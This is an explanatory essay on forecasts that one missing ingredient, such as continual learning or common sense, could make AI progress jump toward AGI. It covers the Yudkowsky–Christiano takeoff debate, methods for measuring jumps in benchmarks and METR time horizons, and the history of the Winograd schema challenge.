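# Claimed missing ingredients for AGI and what followed when each arrived

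## Why one missing ingredient might make AI progress jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though some people set the bar much higher than others. For decades, critics and researchers have named "ingredients", abilities that the AI of their day lacked and would need to become AGI, such as common sense, deliberate reasoning, the manipulation of symbols, the use of tools, and some connection between words and the physical world. Some forecasters go further and make the missing-piece forecast, which is that adding one missing ingredient to an otherwise capable system will cause an abrupt gain.

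If AI lacks one ingredient, adding it might make the system only somewhat more useful, as a better camera does for a phone. Or it might turn a fairly limited assistant into something that outdoes every human scientist within days. Companies and governments could adapt to the milder outcome as it unfolded, but they would have to prepare for the abrupt one beforehand.

### How a language model gets its abilities

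Most of the argument now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, a program adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would give the actual next word a higher probability. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument, so the network acquires a good deal of each. The resulting model can continue a document but often fails to answer a plain question.

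Developers deal with that in post-training, where they train the network further on examples of good answers, people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Practice on checkable problems is a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. It produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers often put the finished model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, notes and repeated tries.

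Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score shows that a model can do those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much more work people get done with the model. Much of the dispute below depends on this distinction.

### The case for a jump

Today's models are already far better than people in some respects. They hold more facts than any person, keep hundreds of pages in view at once and write faster than anyone can read. But they may still lack something that original work requires. One much-discussed candidate is continual learning. A person three months into a job has learned from doing it, while a model that starts each task with the same weights can rely only on its notes from earlier tasks.

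Developers who add the missing ability don't have to rebuild AI's older advantages. The first AI that can carry a research project from question to result will also have encyclopedic knowledge, memory and speed from the start, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Even if its grasp of the new ability is crude, it may be more capable than any person.

The argument depends on the word "requires". If no project can succeed without an ability, all the other strengths are of little use until it arrives, whereas an ability that merely helps adds only its own contribution.

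Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, included a version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter from the same year, sets out the simple equation on which he relied:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be very low if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready. In his equation, the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if recalcitrance fell by a factor of a thousand while effort stayed the same, thirty years of progress would take about eleven days.

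One participant in the reading group objected that a key insight could conceivably arrive after everything else is in place, but that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any project, not just intelligence. Bostrom had also suggested that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by quickly reading the whole internet. The participant doubted that anyone would build such an AI without it having read most of the internet on the way to human level. This was right, since developers of language models started with the internet. Yet it also helps the missing-piece argument in its present form, because the models have already absorbed all that text, and a missing ingredient could let them make full use of it.

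Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the view that the transition to superintelligence will be abrupt, has guessed that it is zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. If the number is zero, pretraining, reinforcement learning and more computing power will be enough to take models from intern to junior developer to senior researcher, perhaps within months, but one step at a time and in huge data centers that a government could at least find. If the number is one or more, models will keep getting better at particular things without becoming general scientists until a researcher has the right idea, which no inspector can monitor, and tries it.

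Steven Byrnes (2025) takes a more radical view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet that one design let humans invent farming, science and computers, none of which has any obvious connection with life on the savannah. He concludes that an algorithm this powerful exists and that nobody has found it. He guesses that once somebody does, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. By the estimate he uses, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so he means roughly 2 × 10²². He expects superintelligence to take at most about thirty person-years of further research, and at most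 about two calendar years, after the new method first does anything impressive.

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, so his is not strictly a missing-piece forecast. The replacement would learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and would not inherit what a language model gains from pretraining. The record of ingredients that developers added to language models is therefore directly relevant to the claim that one more addition will produce AGI, but only slightly relevant to Byrnes's forecast.

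### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the best-known reply, the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He and Yudkowsky debated it in a published exchange in 2021. Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Much of his reasoning is economic. If it makes sense to raise a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, it almost certainly made sense six months earlier to raise half as much for one that could merely transform it, and to collect six months of absurd profits.

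Christiano turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, he expressed the same view in terms of revenue, expecting general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth turns explosive. He isn't certain of any of it. Scott Alexander, in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

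Yudkowsky grants that the slightly worse version will exist but denies that it will matter, because a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. He also asks where to find a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions.

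The Chicago pile and Bitcoin each made something new possible at a definite moment, but the consequences took years. The pile ran at about half a watt on its first day, and Bitcoin had hardly any users in its first year.

Yudkowsky's stronger example is the arithmetic of the chain reaction. The size of each generation of neutrons is the size of the previous one times a multiplication factor. With a factor of 0.999, the population shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size after ten thousand generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000 times larger. Christiano claims that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that the gap between the two may be very small. This seems right about feedback, but it applies to a new ingredient only to the extent that the ingredient helps AI build better AI,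 which is a much narrower condition than being useful.

Yudkowsky often cites chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of our brain technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will aim for it from the start. He argues that if generality is so valuable, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get some of it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says the human case proves that a small design change can open up many domains at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. It does prove that this is possible, but it's hard to infer a rate of progress from a single case in which evolution had no foresight and the results took tens of thousands of years to show.

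### Thresholds, money and simple ideas

The research group AI Impacts surveyed the arguments more broadly in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). The group counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend, and it measures the jump in years of progress at the old rate. Jumps of more than about ten years looked rare across all technologies, and the group had verified about five. It found none of the proposed reasons for treating AGI as an exception convincing, but left the question open.

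One proposed reason is that intelligence might be essentially one algorithm. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a single step, and if it is also valuable, that step will be a big one. AI Impacts replied that society has invented plenty of simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Byrnes concedes that they are rare but offers wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as exceptions. He also argues that a famous and valuable problem can stay open for a very long time, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, after more than 150 years and despite a million-dollar prize.

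Another reason is that steady improvement can cross a threshold where value jumps. A boat that improves steadily will one day be able to reach the next island, and it will suddenly be worth much more to its owner. AI Impacts responded with a hypothetical example about guns. Suppose that guns now fire bullets at 100 meters per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets traveled at just over 500 meters per second than at just under. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Muzzle speed might jump when they succeeded, but value for money would not, because the gun would cost nearly a hundred times more. Nuclear weapons seem to be a real example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but it is not clear that cost-effectiveness did.

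The argument is neat, but it depends on manufacturers being able to reach the threshold by spending more. They know where it is and roughly how to get there. If nobody knows what the last ingredient for AGI is, extra spending may not bring it any closer, and whoever finds it may spend almost nothing. The gun example is more relevant to ingredients that laboratories pursue openly, with large budgets, than to an unexpected insight.

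The argument from uneven skills is the closest to the missing-piece forecast. To replace a person at some job, a machine needs at least the minimum level of every skill involved, and by the time it reaches the minimum on its worst skill, it may be far above human level on the rest. For example, once self-driving cars are safe enough to allow everywhere, they may be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they arrive. AI Impacts replied that machines seldom replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so navigation will not jump when computers take over the driving. The group admitted that its reply does not cover every skill, because a car cannot combine a computer's speed with human steering.

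### What would slow the last step down?

Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual progress to explain what would keep it gradual. They can say of any single advantage, such as speed or easy copying, that developers will have exploited it before AI reaches human level, so it can't cause a jump afterward. But they can't say this of every advantage, because gradual progress requires something to be slow to improve. Byrnes can't think of anything that would let the new method do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

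Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like method would take time to become efficient. Its first version might need a thousand times more computing than a human lifetime of thought to match top experts. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also expects developers to combine the early version with language models, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. Even simple methods can take years to develop, since Greenblatt thinks a thirty-page guide could convey the core of modern language models. He estimates that even for AlphaZero, going from the level of a skilled human Go player to far beyond the champions would take 30 to 300 times more computing.

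Reasoning models fit this pattern fairly well. They were arguably the largest public breakthrough of their time, and OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released the first one, o1. Greenblatt's answer is more concrete than Byrnes's because he names a bottleneck and puts a number on it. But his number, like Byrnes's, is a guess about a method that nobody has invented.

### What past arrivals can show

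If Christiano is right, each ingredient that has already arrived should have appeared first in a poor version, found some use early, and then improved at about the pace of the field or a little faster. A large jump in something that people had long been working to improve would be evidence against his view.

The other side's view is harder to test. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer as jumps in performance, so he expects some jumps in what AI can do. He doesn't expect them to show in the economy, because regulation and slow adoption delay everything else. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gets nobody vaccinated sooner. He expects world output to stay on trend until the end, so steady economic statistics are not evidence for or against his view. Byrnes, who thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, makes no particular prediction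 about what each addition to them should have done.

The record most directly tests forecasts that named a specific ability as the missing ingredient for general intelligence. If developers supplied that ability and little changed, the forecast was wrong. A long run of wrong forecasts is a reason to discount the next one.

That reason is limited, though, because any ingredient that arrived and left AI short of AGI was not the last one, and arithmetic alone may make the last one's effect much larger. For example, a job might have twenty equal steps, with a machine working a hundred times as fast as a person on every step it can do and people doing the rest. When the machine can do ten steps, the job goes twice as fast. At eighteen steps it goes about nine times as fast, at nineteen about seventeen times, and at twenty a hundred times. Someone who had watched the machine master the first nineteen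 steps would have seen progress accelerate, but no sign of how large the final gain would be.

The example assumes that the machine does the twentieth step at full speed from the first day, which Christiano and Greenblatt doubt. If the machine starts at human speed on that step, the whole job goes no faster than when a person did the step. At ten times human speed on that step, the whole job goes about 69 times as fast as a person working alone. The speedup is then gradual instead of a sudden jump, and how long it takes depends on how quickly a new ability gets from its first clumsy version to a fast and reliable one. Past ingredients provide evidence about how quickly that happens.

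## How to date an ingredient's arrival and measure what followed

An ingredient rarely arrives on a single day, so its arrival has three dates: the first demonstration that a system can do it at all, reliable performance, and general release to the public. Companies sometimes release an ability before it works reliably, so the dates don't always come in that order.

In 2021, for example, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. By late 2023, users could connect ChatGPT to such tools through plug-ins. Browsing did not become dependable on either date.

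An ability may spend two years in awkward prototypes after its first demonstration, then reach millions of people within a day of its general release. Dating its arrival from the release makes the change look abrupt, while dating it from the demonstration makes it look gradual. A critic of the missing-piece forecast will be tempted to use the demonstration, because little happens in the months after it, and a supporter will be tempted to use the release.

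A fair test of an ingredient's effect needs a measure on which AI was already making progress before the ingredient arrived. A measure that counts only the new ability will always jump at the first demonstration. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. The group's method would count that as infinitely many years of progress in one step, so it excludes such cases.

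On a measure like that, four things can follow an arrival. In a level jump, the measure rises once above its earlier trend and then continues at the old rate. In a trend break, the rate itself changes and stays changed, with or without a jump at the start. In a gradual gain, the measure stays close to its old trend, but researchers can switch the ingredient off and show that it helps. Steady progress usually needs a supply of new ideas, so an ingredient can matter a good deal without changing the trend. No visible change means that the measure moves as it did before and there is no sign that the ingredient contributed.

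### Counting a jump in years

The procedure for expressing a jump in years of past progress, in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, starts from at least two earlier data points, which give a past rate. Then:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new machine now brings it to 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump put the measure 95 years ahead of the trend. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. The group calls a jump substantial at ten years, large at a hundred, and robust only if the earlier points followed a clear trend. For comparison, chess programs jumped a bit over five years ahead of their trend in 2007.

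Much of this depends on the researchers' judgment. They decide where the past trend begins and whether it is linear or exponential, and after two surprising points in a row they treat the faster rate as the new trend. They also choose what to measure. For the cotton gin, they could measure how much cotton it cleans per minute under perfect laboratory conditions or per worker per day in actual use, and a new design might greatly increase the first figure but barely change the second.

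### Fitting a trend with and without a break

A calculation from one point to the next can't distinguish a jump from the start of faster progress, so researchers fit the data twice. The first fit is one straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time and b is the yearly rate. The second uses one line before the break and another after it, each with its own a and b. A gap between the two lines at the break is a level jump, and a change in slope is a trend break.

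The version with a break always fits past data at least as well as the one without, because it has more numbers to adjust. A commenter raised this objection under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. It is fairer to test how well each version predicts later data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch scored each curve mainly on its errors over the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

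In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested their method on artificial data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months, but it also produced false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in data that had none. On real data, it dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the date of an acceleration doesn't identify its cause.

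It also takes time to learn whether faster progress will last. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* raised the possibility that a recent acceleration came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning until it matched pretraining. If the acceleration then stopped, the apparent trend break would turn out to be a level jump that moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

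### METR's time horizon

METR is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work, and had skilled people do most of them against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

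probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of about ten hours.

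Kwa and colleagues found that 50% time horizons, the length of tasks the best models can do half the time, had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at the same pace. This gap gives a rough estimate of how long reliable performance lags behind a first success. Once the best models can do tasks of a given length half the time, it takes another 14 to 18 months for models to do them 80% of the time, or eight to ten months if horizons double every four months, as they may have since 2024.

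The seven-month figure also makes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold too strict for AI. Ten years at that pace is about a 200,000-fold increase, so models would have to go from doing an hour's work to doing about a century's in one jump. Even a jump equal to one year's progress, a factor of about 3.4, would be large.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. It doesn't cover all kinds of work. The tasks are self-contained, and the people who did them were new to the projects. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

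The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that is only slightly better than the last one will seem to make a jump in level if it crosses the range from two to thirty minutes.

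METR's time horizons are better evidence about trend breaks than about the size of a single jump. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

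### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. A composite index joins many of them into one long series. Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that every score follows one formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program starts every C and D at zero, then adjusts them and the α values until the formula fits the real scores as closely as possible, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

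The models needn't all have taken the same tests. If GPT-2 shares one benchmark with GPT-4, and GPT-4 shares another with GPT-5, the fit can compare GPT-2 with GPT-5. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the researchers set them using WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year.

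A single index of ability can hide the effect of an ingredient that matters for only a few abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their index scores, and worse at working out where a photograph was taken. The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with no change in the models.

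### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training computing would be needed to match the improvement from an ingredient. Researchers test a model trained with an amount of computing C, with and without the ingredient, then estimate the amount C′ that would reach the higher score without the ingredient. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

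Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. On translation the gain is 1, meaning no improvement, even though its tools included a translator.

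Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers make to models after pretraining and sorted them into five kinds. Most helped as much as increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and many as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Adding them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some made each answer at least a hundred times more expensive.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
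|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A specially trained copy of the model rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on math word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
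| Data | InstructGPT, trained on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

These estimates are loose. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the results they took from other papers often gave only a lower limit. Inventors also tend to report the tests on which their method does best. A high gain may only mean that extra training does little for the task. When Google combined carefully cleaned scientific text with a majority vote among many answers, a straight-line extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on one math benchmark, which is hard to take literally.

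Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated if no amount of training would let the bare model do the task, as with agents that run code or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds for this reason. That's unfortunate, because the missing-piece forecast is about abilities that a task requires, and the measure only works for ingredients that help but aren't required.

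Other researchers have since used the measure widely. For instance, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from reasoning training at very roughly tenfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) measured gains directly by training small models with and without an improvement and comparing how many steps each needed to reach the same accuracy. It concluded that some improvements depend on scale, and that these tend to be the larger ones.

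*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to assigning an ingredient a single compute-equivalent gain. In its experiments, an older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's gain therefore depends on the target accuracy. Researchers also can't simply multiply gains together. The separate gains from one set of improvements multiplied to 21.7, but the combined improvements gave a gain of only 7.9.

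*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that favor large models because their computing budgets kept growing, and on a fixed budget they might have found methods that suit small models.

A gain can be roughly converted into years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computing budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, so a 20-fold gain equals about 25 months of budget growth. Methods also improve, and by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Counting both trends shortens the 25 months to about 11. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the needed computing might fall 60-fold a year, which would make the same gain equal to between six and seven months of combined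 progress.

### One arrival on three measures

Suppose that in year 3 a developer releases the first models that can notice and correct their own mistakes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Year | Composite index | Time horizon | Hours saved per worker per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes | 1.0 |
| 1 | 110 | 30 minutes | 1.2 |
| 2 | 120 | 1 hour | 1.4 |
| 3 (release) | 145 | 2 hours | 1.6 |
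| 4 | 155 | 8 hours | 1.8 |
| 5 | 165 | 32 hours | 2.0 |

The index jumps once and then goes back to gaining ten points a year, because the new ability lets models answer a fixed group of questions they had always failed. By AI Impacts' formula, the jump is (145 − 120) ÷ 10 − 1, or 1.5 years of progress at the earlier rate.

In year 3, the time horizon is still exactly on its old doubling trend, so an analyst who stopped there would report no change. The trend then breaks, and the time horizon quadruples every year, because each new model uses the ability better and uncorrected mistakes do the most damage on long tasks.

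Hours saved show no visible change. Employees still check everything the model produces, and checking takes as long as before.

If the developer had shown a crude prototype in year 1 and analysts had counted from that date, they would have seen nothing unusual on any measure for almost two years.

### What can mislead

The floor and ceiling on a benchmark's scores can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a benchmark follows Ho and colleagues' formula with α equal to 2, and a model starts two units below the benchmark's difficulty and improves by one unit a year. Its yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises by 10 points in the first year and by 38 in each of the next two, though the model improves at the same rate throughout.

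METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI noted a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR recalculated this model's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could be steeper once it no longer had to account for odd failures on easy tasks.

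Several ingredients may also arrive together. Epoch AI points out that around the time of the first reasoning models, developers were also doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing for each answer. Causes can be hard to separate even with a developer's cooperation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI's own help had probably driven much of that acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. The best way to separate causes is to remove one ingredient and test again, which outsiders can seldom do.

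Developers also train their models for the kinds of tests people judge them on. The accelerations that Epoch AI found were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. But it's hard to prove that a particular score comes from training for the test. For example, when METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks that the model happened to be very good at.

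The gap between scores and usefulness may be the hardest problem. METR found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a new round of METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this round included longer and more open-ended tasks, and in one of them models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers considered none of the models' tests useful.

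Figures on accepted work, adoption, spending or time saved usually begin later than test scores, partly because no one can collect them until a product has users. Before-and-after comparisons therefore often lack the "before" data.

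## Common sense

About three years after AI was named as a field, John McCarthy, one of its founders, wrote that it lacked common sense. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he pointed out that programs were starting to solve problems that take high intelligence in people, but that some verbal reasoning almost anyone can do was still beyond all of them. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically works out a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. He had presented the paper in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England, according to an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky.

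McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in formal logic. People could improve it by telling it more facts, without knowing how it worked. He reasoned that people must be able to tell a program something before it can learn that thing for itself.

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to tell a computer what everybody knows. His staff wrote down in formal logic the things that people rarely put in print, for example that the dead don't go shopping. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest from it. After more than thirty years and well over a thousand person-years of work, it held roughly 25 million rules and facts. It had some customers in business and government, but it never learned broadly from reading, and today's language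 models did not develop from it.

### A test made of pronouns

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that a program could pass only if it had this kind of knowledge. In 2010 he proposed pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The best-known one begins:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

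The program has to identify which of the two objects is too big. The answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase.

Grammatically, "it" could mean the trophy or the suitcase. A program that always picks the first noun, or always the nearest, gets one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50%. Counting which words tend to occur together doesn't obviously help, since trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. The designers rejected pairs in which these counts would help, such as one about a racecar and a school bus where something "was going so fast". People seem to get the answer from knowing that an object won't fit if it is too large or its container is too small.

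In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full case. They called the test "Google-proof" and wrote that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much", provided nobody had posted the answers online. They came close to predicting that a system trained only on text would fail.

Others doubted that the test would hold up. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to beat the challenge without any understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the systems that scored well above chance.

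### How language models passed it

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at a conference in 2016. In a qualifying round, six systems tried 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published writing. The best got 58% right, so the organizers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to their page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

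Arpit Sharma later wrote a reasoning program that solved 84% of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did the translating. The logic worked well enough, but the hand-built approach was failing because nobody had found a practical way to give the program the knowledge it needed.

Language models got around this because nobody had to write the knowledge down. In 2018 two Google researchers, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and used a model to compare two probabilities:

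P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase")

The program picks the noun that makes the ending more likely. It compares only the probability of the ending, because comparing whole sentences would favor whichever noun is more common in English. The model has no component for pronouns, containers or common sense. It gave sensible probabilities for this sentence because its pretraining text included many passages in which people packed, lifted and lent things and thanked each other.

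These are some of the scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Date | System | Original 273 schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules plus automated searches for relevant knowledge | 57.1% | – |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra practice on pronouns | 72.5% | – |
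| August 2019 | BERT, with extra practice on pronouns and everyday facts | 75.5% | – |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra practice on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, with extra practice on WinoGrande and other tests | – | 91.3% |
| | People | 92.1% (on 143 of them) | 94% |

From June 2018 to August 2019, the best score on the original schemas rose about ten points a year. It then rose 14.6 points in three months, which AI Impacts' formula counts as a jump of about 1.2 years ahead of the earlier trend. But the model that set the higher score, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of Google's BERT, had also been trained on some 40,000 pronoun questions. Scores for models without that extra training rose from 63.7% to 70.7% to 88.3%, or about ten points a year and then about fourteen. That looks much more like steady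 progress, though three scores are weak evidence of a trend.

The 40,000 questions came from WinoGrande, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had built as a harder replacement. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences. They then used RoBERTa to convert each sentence into numbers, trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, which left about 12,000.

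The harder set stayed difficult for less than two years. Kocijan and colleagues also found it badly flawed. In one question, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the task is to pick which of them had terrible nerves. Word association alone is enough to answer it. The filter had also removed one half of many pairs, so more than half of the remaining questions had no twin. Without the twin, a program can rely on a superficial cue and not be marked wrong on the matching sentence.

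### Knowledge or statistical cues?

Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 original schemas. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people repair roofs more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%, so such obvious associations can't explain a score of 90%.

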